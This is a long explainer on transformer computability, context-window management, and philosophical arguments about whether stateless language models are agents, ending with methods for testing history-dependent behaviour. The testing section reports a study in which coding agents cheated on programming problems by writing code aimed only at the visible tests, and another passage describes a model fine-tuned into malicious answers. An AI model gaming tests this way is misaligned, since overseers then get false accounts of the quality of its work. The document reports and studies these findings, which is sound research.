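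For one direction of the proof, a Turing machine can keep the latest s(n) tokens on its tape, compute the transformer's next token, delete the oldest token and repeat. For the other direction, the window serves as the queue. The model reads the oldest token in the window, and the token it writes becomes the newest. The tape's contents pass through the window repeatedly, with small changes each time.

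The window has to grow with the memory that a problem needs, not with the time it takes. A counter with 40 binary digits can count past a trillion, and the model needs only the current 40 digits in its window, not all the earlier numbers. But to keep the window small, the model has to copy the digits repeatedly, so imitating t steps of a Turing machine takes a number of tokens proportional to t × s(n), where s(n) is the memory the machine uses on an input of length n.

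In Cui and colleagues' terms, this is still a family of models because the window depends on the input length. But the models differ only in the formula for encoding positions, and all the other weights stay the same.

Li and Wang also assume that attention gives all its weight to the best match, however many other tokens there are. In ordinary attention, as shown earlier, competitors dilute that weight. Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, study a fixed transformer with ordinary attention and L layers. They prove that changing one token of an n-token input, other than the last, changes the model's final scores by at most

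C × (ln n)^(L−1) / n,

where C is a constant that depends on the model. With two layers, this limit is about 500 times smaller at a million tokens than at a thousand. C may be very large, so the formula doesn't predict the length at which any real model would fail. At limited precision, however, small attention weights eventually round to zero and the codes for positions start to repeat. Qiao and colleagues prove that no fixed transformer of this kind can then do arithmetic on expressions of every length, even if it writes out its steps.

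### Memory that the system can overwrite

A system can avoid these limits by keeping its data outside the window, in a store it can read and overwrite. To compare two long strings, it needs only one symbol from each in the window at a time and a note of what to do next.

*Computability of Agentic Systems* (Viriyasuthee, 2026) gives a construction close to Turing's worker and his note. The store is a chain of small records, one for each square of the tape. At each step, a stateless model reads the current record and its neighbours, rewrites the current record and moves to one of the neighbours. The record it has just left always holds the Turing machine's state. The model needs only a finite table of rules, and the chain can be as long as the computation requires, so the system is Turing-complete.

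The operations a store allows limit what an agent can compute. Many agents divide a task into subtasks, finish each one and return to the task above it without revising finished work. Viriyasuthee proves that, when each task has a limited number of subtasks and each record a limited size, such an agent is equivalent to a pushdown automaton, which is a finite automaton with a stack. Given two strings, it can check whether the second is the first one backwards, because a stack returns symbols in reverse order, but it can't check whether the two are equal. The more powerful recursive systems in the previous section could read at least the whole input within each call.

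Searching old records doesn't automatically remove this limit. A model with a fixed-size window can compose only finitely many different queries, so it can't address every record individually in an ever-growing store. A tape avoids this problem because "one step left" works however long the tape is. Viriyasuthee's search-based system becomes Turing-complete only when its queries can also depend on its current position in the records.

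### How much the theorems matter in practice

Every physical computer has limited memory, so strictly speaking a laptop is also a finite automaton, yet it can compare two files. The million-token window discussed earlier can hold about 2.2 megabytes, more memory than most home computers had in the 1980s. A system with such a window is still a finite automaton, but we can infer little from that about which everyday tasks it can do.

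Universality is an equally weak guide. In *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026) reduced the universal Lag system to 1,857 rules and found a prompt that made Llama 4 apply them all. They then showed that models with random, untrained weights can apply the rules too. For each one, they trained two small networks to translate the symbols into and out of a code to which the model happened to respond correctly. Since untrained models can be universal, universality can't explain why trained models are useful. They accept this and conclude that training makes a model easier to program.

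They also argue that when a language model fails at a task, the prompt is in principle at fault, since some prompt exists for any computable behaviour. This is true of their extended form of decoding with unlimited text, but the prompt may be impossible to find or far too slow to use. At 100 model calls a second, the single move to the right in a 100-token queue would take almost three hours.

Cui and colleagues point out that if the context manager can run Python programs, the system is Turing-complete whatever the transformer does. Most coding agents have a tool that runs code, so the question of Turing-completeness is trivial for them. To get theorems that distinguish between systems, Cui and colleagues had to restrict the context manager to a few simple operations, such as adding to the end of a queue or removing its first few tokens.

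Like the theorems about written steps, these assume that the model never makes a mistake. Qiao and colleagues prove that an agent can imitate any Turing machine if it has a store, some simple tools and suitable transformers for choosing and carrying out each step. They tested this approach on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with up to 30 operations. One call chose the next operation, another worked it out, and the program replaced that part of the expression with the result. On expressions with 30 operations, the three models they tested were 18 to 35 percentage points more accurate this way than when they answered in a single reply. On short expressions, the method sometimes did no better or did worse, because each additional call could introduce a mistake.

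For GLM-4.5-Air, accuracy over all the expressions rose from 73% to 83%. Of the 216 remaining failures, 60 came from choosing the wrong operation, 66 from wrong arithmetic, and 90 from replies that were cut off or in the wrong format. All the expressions fit easily in the window, so this experiment measures the benefit of working in small steps and overwriting the results, not the benefit of avoiding a full window.

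### How current systems make room

What a system can still use after its window fills up depends on the method it uses to make room.

| Method | What the model can no longer read | Who decides | Can it come back? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dropping the oldest messages | Whole messages | The program, by age | Only if the program has kept them |
| Automatic summary | Details that the summary leaves out | The program decides when, the model decides what | Only from a saved original |
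| Notes or old text with a search tool | Whatever the search doesn't return | The model or program stores, the search selects | Yes, with a better search |
| Deletion by the model | Messages it deletes | The model | Source documents can, deleted working may not |
| Paging | Old tool results | The program, mostly by age | Files can, but some command results can't |
| Latent state | The exact text outside the window | A learned update rule | Not from the state itself |

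Automatic summaries are common in long sessions. In Mason's collection of 857 coding sessions, 154 were continuations that began after Claude Code had summarised a conversation that was nearing its limit. Summarising is difficult because the model has to choose what to keep before it knows what the user will ask next.

The experiments with LiveMem, the model with a fixed-size internal memory described earlier, show how much this depends on the task. For comparison, Liu and colleagues had Qwen3-4B read long texts in parts and rewrite a text memory after each part. On questions about long books, it got 32% right, compared with 12% when the program cut off the beginning of the text. But when the history consisted of labelled examples of bank customers' requests, accuracy fell from 77% to zero. The rewritten memory had evidently lost the examples the model needed to label new requests.

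Storing the original text and searching it avoids that loss, but the model can use a stored passage only if the search finds it. In the same tests, retrieval did best on long chats, but it scored only 12% on one set of questions that required combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, compared with 82% for the model that read only the end of the text.

### Models that delete their own context

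In *The Pensieve Paradigm*, Liu, Liang and colleagues (2026) trained models to manage their own context windows. Their model, StateLM, has tools for searching a document, reading part of it, writing notes and deleting messages. In a typical cycle, it finds a passage, notes the important facts, and deletes both the passage and the messages in which it made the note. A short marker replaces each deleted message. The model keeps its notes and can read the document again.

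The StateLM researchers began with 4-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3 and trained them on examples from Claude Opus 4.1, keeping only those that had a correct answer and didn't delete text too late. Further training rewarded correct answers and penalised wrong or unfinished ones. StateLM selects what to delete during a task, but the researchers partly shaped when it deletes by filtering the training examples.

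The table compares the 14-billion-weight StateLM, before the further training, with the ordinary Qwen3 model of the same size.

| Test | Qwen3-14B | StateLM-14B |
|---|---|---|
| Questions about novels | 77.9% | 84.2% |
| Questions about long chats | 54.1% | 64.4% |
| Research across many documents | 5.5% | 51.3% |

In the first two tests, StateLM did better with chosen contents in a 32,000-token window than Qwen3 did with a 128,000-token window. The gap in the research test is less informative because the inputs averaged 552,000 tokens, far more than Qwen3 could read, while StateLM could search all of them.

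Giving the same tools to models without this training is a better test of whether the training mattered. The untrained 14-billion-parameter model correctly answered at most about 30% of the questions on long documents, often because its window overflowed. The much larger Qwen3-235B, also without the training but with a 256,000-token window, scored 67% on the chats and 55% on the research test. Evidently, small models need training to manage their context, while a large one can do it from instructions.

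StateLM's keyword search misses passages that express an idea in different words. The model is also relatively weak on questions about a user's preferences, which people often reveal only indirectly. In long tasks, the markers left by deleted messages can fill up the window.

### Paging

Operating systems have long handled limited memory by paging, which moves data a program isn't using to disk and brings it back on request. Mason built a similar program for coding assistants. It removes tool results over 500 bytes from the context window once they are more than four user messages old. It replaces a file's contents with a line containing the file's name and size and a suggestion to reread it if necessary. Removing the results of commands and searches can lose them permanently, because they may be impossible to reproduce. The model can also issue requests to remove files it no longer needs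 or to bring them back.

Mason first replayed 29 recorded sessions and simulated 1.4 million removals. The model later requested the removed content in only 0.03% of cases. In a live session of 681 turns, however, the program made 680 removals and the model requested removed content 659 times, a rate of 97%. The model was working with more files than the program would keep, so for much of the session the program removed files that the model then reread.

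The replay was bound to give a low figure because the files had never left the window in the recorded sessions, so the model had little reason to ask for them again. Only a live test can show what a model does when the text is missing. In a more typical live session, paging increased the free part of the window from 7% to 43%, and the model had to reread one of the four files the program had removed. That file was the work plan, which was old but still important.

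Mason argues that a program should remove a file unless the model will need it on the very next turn. Keeping a 5,000-token file for 20 turns means processing 100,000 tokens, while rereading it once means processing 5,000. But this comparison leaves out the discount for repeated text. At a 90% discount, the 20 turns cost as much as 10,000 ordinary tokens. Removing the file also stops the service from reusing its saved work on the text after it. If 50,000 tokens follow the file, reprocessing them adds the equivalent of 45,000 ordinary tokens to the next call, so keeping the file would have been cheaper.

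### Carrying a state past the window

At each new token, a learned rule fades some of the contents of LiveMem's fixed-size block of numbers, erases information that would interfere with the new item, and adds that item. Nobody chooses which facts to keep, and a person can't read the block to check whether it still contains Nadia's name.

Almost all of the improvement from 22% to 30% on questions about long chats, reported earlier, came from the training or the added parts of the model, not from information the block held about the lost text. When Liu and colleagues gave the trained model only the recent text and an empty block, it scored 29.4%, compared with 30.2% when the block had processed the whole history. Across the six tests they reported for this version, the stored history added between 0.8 and 4.2 percentage points.

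The block may matter more on questions where all the evidence has left the window. On those questions, LiveMem scored over ten points higher than the original Qwen model, although the training could again explain some of the difference. LiveMem's accuracy fell only slightly as the evidence moved further into the past.

Because the block has a fixed size, LiveMem is still a finite automaton, but its state is no longer just the text in the window. A machine could rebuild a lost key-value cache from that text, but to rebuild LiveMem's block it would have to process the entire history again, including the parts the model can no longer read.

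## The argument that a stateless model cannot be an agent

In nearly all the systems described so far, a goal or a fact survives from one step to the next because a program stores text and sends it back to the model. Some researchers take this as a reason to deny that a language model is an agent, meaning something that acts on goals and beliefs of its own. Their argument has three premises:

1. The model keeps nothing between calls.
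2. An agent must carry its goals and beliefs through time in its own internal state.
3. The text in the prompt is not the model's internal state.

Therefore the model is not an agent.

Perrier and Bennett (2025) make a version of this argument in *Stop Acting Like Language Model Agents Are Normal Agents*. They hold that something is an agent only if we can distinguish it from its surroundings, it remains the same thing within and across sessions, and it doesn't contradict itself. They argue that a stateless model has trouble meeting these conditions because it can't recall an earlier commitment unless somebody puts it back into the prompt.

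The conclusion follows from the premises, but whether the premises are true depends on what "the model" refers to.

| What "the model" refers to | Does it keep anything about the conversation? | Is the text part of it? | Does the argument apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The function f | No | No, the text is its input | Yes, if premise 2 is true |
| The decoding loop | Yes, until the reply ends | Yes | Not while the reply lasts |
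| The system | Yes, as long as it stores the text | Yes | No, because premises 1 and 3 are false |

Perrier and Bennett extend the conclusion to the whole system. They write that memory is "just another form of context" and that adding it never changes the model. Adding memory does leave f unchanged, but a system can have a property that one of its parts lacks, as the calculator that stores its last result does.

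The argument is stronger when it concerns control, because how long a goal survives depends on how a user or program selects, shortens and rearranges the stored text. Two agents can also share one store of memories, or one agent can switch between several, which makes it hard to say how many agents there are. These are good reasons to expect such agents to be unstable, but instability comes in degrees and doesn't show that stored text can't carry a goal.

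*The Narrative Continuity Test* (2025) similarly claims that systems can carry text forward "without an identity-bearing state that constrains generation". But saved text does constrain what a model generates, since changing the name in Nadia's first message changes her label. The constraint is not always reliable, as the models that reported outdated values showed.

### What stays the same between calls

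According to *Existential Conversations with Large Language Models* (2024), no computation happens between a chatbot's turns, or even between one token and the next. If a chatbot tells a user that it often thinks about human history, it can't be doing so while waiting for the user's next message.

A dormant system can still be an agent. A person under a general anaesthetic still plans to sell their house next month, because their brain preserves the plan. The argument therefore depends on the stronger claim that nothing in the model preserves a goal while it is idle.

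That claim is true of goals that arise in a conversation, but the weights persist and can carry lasting tendencies. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) describes an experiment by Dunefsky and Cohan, who trained a model to answer a coding question with a command that deletes files. The model then gave malicious answers to unrelated questions, such as naming Hitler as a dinner guest. The tendency carried over to new conversations without any text to transmit it.

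Perrier and Bennett anticipate the objection that weights are a kind of memory. They reply that nobody can say exactly where in the weights a memory is, and that what the model retrieves may be wrong. Both are often true of human memory too. The better reply is that the weights don't change during use. They can carry a general tendency to be helpful from one call to the next, but not the particular goal of writing a label for Nadia's plant.

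### Otto's notebook

Premise 2 requires an agent's state to be internal. The best-known challenge to this requirement concerns people, but Perrier and Bennett themselves allow an exception for corporations, which have no body or brain and depend on stable institutions such as the law for their identity.

In *The extended mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) imagine Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he needs to remember in a notebook he always carries. He hears about an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art in New York, looks up the address in his notebook, and walks to 53rd Street. Inga recalls the address from memory and walks there too. We say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers argue that we should say the same of Otto before he opens his notebook, because the entry plays the same part in explaining what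 he does as Inga's memory plays in explaining what she does.

Clark and Chalmers object to saying instead that Otto believes only that the address is in his notebook. He uses the notebook all the time, so we would have to mention it when explaining almost everything he does. They consider this as pointless as explaining everything Inga does through her beliefs about her own memory.

Clark and Chalmers also describe a Twin Otto, who is physically identical to Otto but once wrote down 51st Street in his notebook by mistake, so he walks there. They conclude that the difference between the two men's beliefs is in the notebooks. This is like changing "Nadia" to "Maria" in a saved message while leaving the model unchanged.

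Not every written record is part of someone's mind. Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one.

| Feature of Otto's notebook | Does text in the context window have it? |
|---|---|
| He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant | Yes, the model reads the window in every forward pass |
| The information is easily available | Usually, though outdated entries can interfere |
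| He automatically accepts what he finds there | For some of the text |
| He consciously accepted the information earlier, and it is there for that reason | Not for text that others wrote |

Some of the text in a context window is there only for the model to examine. An agent that opens a web page full of false claims, for example, shouldn't believe them. A model also doesn't always accept words that appear to be its own, as Lindsey's experiment with the forced word showed.

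Even if we leave consciousness out of the fourth condition, a transcript doesn't meet it very well. Otto chooses what to write down, whereas a chat program saves everything either party says. A transcript is more like a recording of every conversation Otto has had. The private notes that models kept in Hangman are a closer match, because the models decided what to put in them. Notes stored outside the window have to be retrieved by a search, so they meet the first two conditions only if the system consults them regularly and finds the right ones.

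Otto already wants to see the exhibition and uses his notebook only to find out where to go, whereas in an agent built from prompts, the goal itself may be in the text. Otto's case therefore shows at most that an agent can keep some of its beliefs outside its body, not that a stateless function and a notebook together make an agent.

The philosophers Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenic Kirk-Giannini argue that language agents can have beliefs and desires. These systems store observations, plans and goals as text and pass them to a language model whose output determines what the system does. On their view, a language agent can have beliefs and desires because the stored text plays the right part in producing its behaviour. Their argument is about the whole system, so someone can accept it and still deny that the model by itself is an agent.

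In *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, Goldstein and Levinstein (2024) look for internal representations and dispositions to act in the model itself. They argue that language models meet the main conditions of several theories of representation. They treat action as a separate question because something can represent without acting, as a map does.

### Objections to the notebook argument

Brie Gertler, a critic of Clark and Chalmers, separates their claim about mental processes, such as using a calculator to think, from their claim about beliefs. She considers the claim about beliefs more contentious, and it is the one that matters for premise 2.

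Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa object that written words have meaning only because people gave it to them, whereas thoughts have meaning without anyone interpreting them. If they are right, neither Otto's notes nor a prompt can be a belief. A defender of language agents could reply that the text is only the stored form, and that the model forms its own representations when it processes the text. The defender would then have to show that those representations have meaning without anyone interpreting them.

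Another objection is that Otto has to look at his notebook, while Inga just remembers. Clark and Chalmers reply that this assumes what it is supposed to prove, since reading the notebook counts as perceiving something external only if the notebook is not already part of Otto's mind. The contrast is also hard to draw for a language model, which reads its own notes and the user's messages through the same attention mechanism and has no other way of remembering the conversation.

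The objection that control remains in Otto's brain is harder to answer. Otto decides what goes into the notebook and when to open it, but in many chat systems a context manager controls both by following simple rules. The objection is weaker against systems such as StateLM, in which the model writes and deletes its own notes.

Clark and Chalmers concede that one can consistently reject their view by counting only the beliefs a person is entertaining at a given moment. But this can't be used to defend premise 2, because Inga would then have no belief about the museum while she is thinking about lunch, and people wouldn't carry their beliefs through time either.

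### A notebook that others can edit

Suppose Nadia uses a shopping agent that keeps the note "Buy an aloe for at most £10." Somebody changes the limit to £100 overnight, and the agent spends £60 in the morning. Under the first three conditions, spending up to £100 is now the agent's goal, because it consults the note, finds it easily and accepts it. The fourth condition rules this out, because the agent never accepted that limit before somebody wrote it down.

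Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe what someone else had written in his notebook, but decline to give a general answer. They are also unsure about the fourth condition, since people might acquire beliefs through subliminal perception or memory tampering.

Imposing the condition has the strange result that two agents in the same state can have different goals. Two copies of the agent could have the same model and the same note, which reads £100, but one recorded a limit that Nadia set, while an intruder changed the other's note to that figure. The copies are in the same state by Myhill and Nerode's criterion, because they will respond identically to everything that happens next, yet under the condition their goals would differ. Clark and Chalmers recognise that the condition makes a belief depend partly on its history.

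Both ways of speaking are useful. We need only the present note to predict what the agent will buy, but to decide who is responsible for the extra £50, we also need to know who changed the note.

The mere possibility of tampering doesn't disqualify a record, because a surgeon could in principle alter Inga's memory too. But context managers and developers routinely edit prompts. The recent checks on reasoning traces make that part of the record harder to edit unnoticed, and in this respect more like memory in a brain.

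### What persists through a conversation

If the agent is something larger than f, we need to know when it is still the same agent. Different machines may answer Nadia's messages, and the service may switch to a different model partway through the conversation. Chalmers (2025), in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, asks what a user like Nadia is talking to. Beckmann and Butlin set out his four main candidates.

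| Candidate | Same after a change of machine? | Same after a change of model? | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model, as an abstract function | Yes | No | It doesn't change during a conversation, and it behaves very differently in different ones |
| The hardware running the model | No | No | One conversation can use many machines, and one machine can handle many conversations |
| The virtual instance: the model as it runs in one conversation | Yes | No | A conversation that switches models contains several |
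| The thread: a series of virtual instances that take over the same conversation | Yes | Yes | It can join very different models |

Chalmers favours the thread. He calls it a quasi-agent with quasi-beliefs and quasi-desires, which means that we can interpret its behaviour as if it had beliefs and desires, whether or not it has them. A thread is like an online shopping basket, which remains the same basket wherever the shop stores its contents.

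Beckmann and Butlin report that Jonathan Birch rejects all four candidates. On a common view of personal identity, a person persists because their memories, beliefs and character carry over from one moment to the next. Birch argues that successive forward passes share only the transcript and similar weights, which is too little to count as persistence of this kind. He therefore calls the apparent conversational partner a "persisting interlocutor illusion".

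Beckmann and Butlin reply that attention connects the passes much more closely. When Llama 3 70B processes its 101st token, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 key-value heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), each carrying 128 numbers. Together the links carry about 8.2 million numbers, some of which represent facts or plans, such as the decision to end a line with "rabbit".

A service can rebuild all the data in the cache, so the amount of data doesn't settle the matter. When the service rebuilds the cache between two replies, only the transcript and the weights link the replies, as Birch says. Within a reply, the cache is another causal link, which Birch's description omits.

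Beckmann and Butlin accept that services rebuild caches, and offer two interpretations. Either a new virtual instance begins on each machine by repeating its predecessor's history, or a single instance stops and resumes once the cache is rebuilt. We can explain what the system does without choosing between them. The same model will recover the same plan from the same text, and it would be odd if the number of agents in a chat depended on how long a provider paid to store a cache.

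A change of model matters more, because the new model can read the old one's words but not its plan. Suppose the first model has written "His hunger" and is planning to use the word "rabbit". A second model that takes over there might continue "grew into a lifelong habit." Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains successive minds rather than one thread.

But if the first model had written down that the line should end in "rabbit", the second could have carried out the plan. A change of model can therefore preserve some of a conversation's commitments and lose others. The thread is the right unit for following commitments that are in the text, and the virtual instance is the right unit for those that are only in the cache.

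### The character and the model

Shanahan and colleagues, who proposed the twenty-questions check, treat the apparent agent as a character that the model plays. When a chatbot says that it wants to help, we can say that the character wants to help without attributing that wish to the model. The text so far usually fits several characters, just as the answers so far in a game of twenty questions usually fit several objects.

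Shanahan has since argued in *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) that a chatbot's "I" can refer to different things in different contexts. This helps explain why a statement like "I have changed my mind" can be true of a conversation but false of the weights.

Calling a model's actions role play doesn't make them less real. If a character the model plays orders a plant with Nadia's bank card, the money leaves her account. The description is most useful as a warning that a goal the character expresses may not guide the model in another conversation, or after the text changes.

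Some characters last longer than this picture suggests. Beckmann and Butlin describe work by Lu and colleagues, who had three open models play 275 roles and compared the models' average internal vectors. In each model, the main difference was between roles close to the usual helpful assistant, such as librarian, and more exotic ones, such as ghost and demon. Training seems to make the assistant a stable character that the model returns to by default.

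Beckmann and Butlin therefore add two candidates to the list: a character within a single conversation, and a character across all the conversations in which a model adopts it. The second could persist between two chats that have no text in common, though it would not know in one chat what a user had said in the other.

### A machine that looks up every reply

The opposite mistake would be to infer agency from behaviour alone, for example because a system pursues a goal sensibly through a long conversation. In *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block (1981) describes a machine to challenge a similar inference about intelligence.

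The number of possible hour-long typed conversations is finite. Block imagines a large team of programmers who list every one in which the machine's replies are sensible, perhaps by working out what his Aunt Bertha would say. When the user types sentence A, the machine finds the listed conversations that begin with A, picks one at random and gives its second sentence, B. If the user then types C, the machine looks for conversations that begin with A, B and C. Another version stores one reply for each possible history in a branching tree.

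The machine could respond sensibly to anything, yet Block says that it has "the intelligence of a toaster". The same reasoning applies to agency. On one branch of the tree, the machine might suggest a plan for Nadia's garden, return to it forty messages later and revise it when she objects, but the programmers did all the planning before she typed anything.

Like f, Block's machine is stateless, because its next reply depends only on the conversation so far. But that can't be why it isn't an agent. We could have it store its place in the tree instead of searching from the beginning each time. It would then have an internal state that it updated with every message, and it would be no more of an agent than before. It lacks a process that works out what to do. Block calls this "richness" of information processing, which may involve general principles of learning and problem solving, and admits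 that he can't define it further.

A trained transformer differs from this machine in how it produces its replies. Block considers a rough estimate of 10^15 meaningful twenty-word sentences, which allows 10^1500 possible hour-long conversations of 100 sentences each. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights holds only 1.6 × 10^13 bits, so it can't store a list of those conversations and has to reuse the same calculations for many different texts. Block's machine would need a separate entry for every name Nadia might have had, whereas attention can copy a name that no programmer anticipated. The lookup machine also has no intermediate step like the "spider" that researchers swapped for "ant" inside Claude.

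For a model with a fixed context window, someone could in principle write a table that lists every text that fits in the window, with the probability the model assigns to each possible next token. Nobody could build this table for a large model, but it would give the same replies as the model, so a user could not tell the two apart by conversing with them.

It also matters little that both owe their abilities to people. Block says his machine would be just as unintelligent if it had come into existence by accident. He also accepts that a machine whose designers had equipped it to learn and solve problems would have an intelligence of its own. A model that recites a memorised passage comes closer to looking up an answer, but it can't handle most conversations that way.

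One objection is that the lookup machine could never exist, because it would need more entries than there are particles in the universe. Block replies that it only has to be logically possible, since he is attacking a definition of intelligence. This is a good defence, but it limits what follows from his argument. Because no real machine could store all those conversations, sensible replies over a long and varied conversation are strong evidence that a system is doing more than looking them up. Short conversations are much weaker evidence. Block mentions Joseph Weizenbaum's 1960s program of about two hundred lines, which imitated a psychiatrist well enough to fool people for a while.

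The philosopher Daniel Dennett suggested amending the definition so that a system counts as intelligent only if it avoids this explosion in the number of possibilities. Block answers that the amendment concedes his main point, because it sets a condition on what happens inside the system. *Behaviorism and psychologism*, a later reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour, not its internal processing, shows that it lacks intelligence. If so, better behavioural tests could tell us more about whether a system is intelligent than Block allows.

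Block also describes a machine closer to a chatbot playing a character. It contains a complete description of a person's psychology and uses it to calculate what that person would say. He suggests that the machine simulates the person's thoughts without having them, though he only sketches an argument for this. In a footnote he accepts that some machines of this general kind would be intelligent, depending on whether their states cause one another in the way ours do.

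We can apply this standard to each plan separately. Claude 3.5 Haiku's early representation of "rabbit" helped cause the ending of its line. That is much of what an intention does in a person, so there is little reason to call the plan merely simulated. By contrast, when a chatbot says it has thought of a number and then denies all ten possibilities, only the character the model is playing has chosen a number.

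## How to test agent-like behaviour that depends on prompt history

In the "rabbit" rhyme study, researchers changed something inside the model. An experimenter can also change the text outside it, by restoring the history a system had before it acted, altering one part and running the system again. This shows what the behaviour depends on, whether or not the system counts as an agent.

### What a result describes

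A report of how often a model cheats has to specify the model, the text it read, and the program that supplied the text. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) found that agents running on OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated on programming problems in 4 of 68 cases (6%) when the record of their teammates' work was empty. Agents working alone cheated in 30 of 68 cases (44%) after reading one extra sentence, which told them that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. The weights were the same in both conditions, so neither rate is a property of the model alone.

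| What to report | Details | Why it matters |
|---|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, and any setting for how much it reasons | Two versions can react differently to the same history |
| Decoding settings | Temperature, other limits on sampling, number of runs | A single run may be an unlikely draw |
| Context manager | Window length, what it drops or summarises, and when | Two programs can show the same model different text |
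| Text carried over | The exact messages, notes, summaries and tool results at the moment of decision | This is the history under test |
| Reasoning traces | Whether the system kept, dropped or summarised them | The visible messages may not contain the reason for an action |

Long-running agents need a longer list because, as Ding and colleagues point out, they also store permissions, passwords, lists of open tasks and conditions that trigger actions. These can affect what the system does without appearing in the prompt. For example, an agent whose password for one supplier's website has expired may appear to have become biased against that supplier.

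### An agent that drops a supplier

Suppose a bakery uses an agent to order flour every week from one of two suppliers, Hill or Marsh. The agent's instructions are to buy cheaply and never run out. Hill is slightly cheaper, and the agent orders from it for nine weeks. The ninth delivery arrives two days late. In weeks 10, 11 and 12, the agent orders from Marsh. For each order, the context manager gives the model the last four weeks of orders and deliveries and a file of notes that the model can edit.

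The owner might say that the agent no longer trusts Hill. There are at least five possible explanations:

- **Chance.** The model rates the suppliers about equally and happened to pick Marsh three times. With even odds, this would happen one time in eight.
- **Habit.** Something led the model to order from Marsh once, and since then it has repeated its latest order.
- **Late delivery.** Every week the model reads that Hill was late and decides against it again.
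- **Written rule.** After the late delivery, the model wrote "Don't use Hill" in its notes, and it now follows the note.
- **Missing record.** In week 12 the model can see only two of Hill's nine deliveries, and one of those two was late.

To choose between them, an experimenter can restore the exact input for week 12 and intervene in six ways.

1. **Replay the same history many times.** This separates chance from a stable tendency. If the odds were even, 20 replays would all favour Marsh only about once in a million attempts.
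2. **Edit one recorded fact.** The experimenter changes "two days late" to "on time" and leaves everything else alone. This separates reliance on that fact from reliance on the rest of the text.
3. **Clear the window but keep the notes.** This separates what the model wrote down for itself from what it picks up by rereading past orders.
4. **Give the transcript to another model.** This separates the effect of the text from the effect of one model's weights.
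5. **Fork the history and question each branch.** As in the forked Hangman dialogues, the experimenter makes several copies and asks each a different question. One copy has to say whether Hill is reliable enough to use, another has to say what to do if Marsh sells out, and a third places the order. This separates a consistent policy from answers that the model makes up as it goes along.
6. **Change only the context manager.** The program now shows all eleven weeks instead of four. This separates the model's judgement from the program's choice of what to show it.

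The table gives the result that each explanation predicts. For the fork, it gives the answer to whether Hill is reliable enough.

| Intervention | Chance | Habit | Late delivery | Written rule | Missing record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replay | Both suppliers | Marsh | Marsh | Marsh | Marsh |
| Edit the fact | Both | Marsh | Hill | Marsh | Hill |
| Keep only the notes | Both | Hill | Hill | Marsh | Hill |
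| Another model | Both, perhaps at other odds | Marsh, if it also repeats orders | Marsh, if it also objects to one late delivery | Marsh, if it follows the notes | Marsh, if it also objects to one in two |
| Fork | Answers vary | Yes, though it orders from Marsh | No, because of week 9 | No, because of the rule | No, because half its deliveries are late |
| Show all eleven weeks | Both | Marsh | Marsh | Marsh | Hill |

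No single row is conclusive, but every column is different, so the rows together can tell them apart. The question about Marsh selling out also tests the written rule. A model that compares the suppliers would go back to Hill rather than run out of flour, while one that applies its note rigidly might order nothing.

Causes can also form a chain. If the late delivery led the model to write the rule, editing the delivery record in week 12 changes nothing, because the rule is still in the notes. The experimenter would have to make the edit at the end of week 9, before the model wrote the rule, and replay from there. The replay also has to keep everything outside the text the same. If Hill has raised its prices since week 12 and the agent looks them up, the replay will differ from the original run in two ways.

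### One task spread over several messages

How a conversation delivers a task can matter even when the information stays the same. Laban and Hayashi (2025), in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, tested 15 models on six kinds of task, including writing code and solving word problems. In one problem, Jay can make 20 snowballs an hour, two melt every 15 minutes, and the model must work out how long he needs to make 60. In one version, the model read the whole problem at once. In another, a second model played the user and revealed one piece per message, starting with the question and adding the numbers later. In a third, the model received all the pieces as a list in a single message.

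Each model attempted 600 instructions ten times each in the original wording, as a list of pieces, and with the pieces spread over several messages. Scores for the list averaged 95% of those for the original wording, so the rewording did little harm. Spreading the pieces over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. The models' best runs got only 16% worse, but the gap between their good and bad runs more than doubled. The models often guessed missing details, gave a full answer too early, and kept relying on it after the user had supplied the real details. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, were no better at avoiding this.

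Laban and Hayashi also tried having the program repeat the user's earlier messages. The table shows the average scores on four of the tasks.

| How the model received the task | GPT-4o mini | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording, one message | 86.8 | 93.0 |
| All the pieces, one message | 84.4 | 90.9 |
| One piece per message | 50.4 | 59.1 |
| One new piece per message, repeating the earlier ones | 61.8 | 65.3 |
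| One piece per message, then all the pieces again | 66.5 | 76.6 |

The second and last rows make the most useful comparison. In both, the final message contains everything needed for the task, but in the last row a conversation comes before it. That conversation lowered GPT-4o's score by about 14 points and GPT-4o mini's by about 18.

The users were simulated and the models date from 2025 or earlier, so the size of the drop may not apply to current models. The more lasting finding is probably that a score from a single complete prompt doesn't predict how the same model will do when its own early guesses are part of the history.

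### A history of mistakes

Laban and Hayashi's split conversations were both longer and full of premature answers. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, separated the effect of length from that of earlier errors. They gave models a list that paired 100 common words with numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the user named a word, and the model had to add that word's number to a running total.

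Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of the Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models in this test, Qwen3-32B, got through 15 turns without a mistake less than half the time. A model with a constant 1% chance of error per turn would reach that point after 69 turns:

ln(0.5) / ln(0.99) ≈ 69.

Its accuracy on each turn would also stay level, whereas the real models became less accurate as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues found the same decline at temperature zero, so sampling doesn't explain it.

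They then replaced the models' earlier answers with invented ones, varied how many were wrong, and measured accuracy on turn 100. An answer counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even when that total was wrong, so the planted errors didn't automatically make later answers wrong. When the history was correct, models with more than 200 billion weights were almost perfect on turn 100, so a long history alone did them little harm. Their accuracy fell as the number of errors in the history rose.

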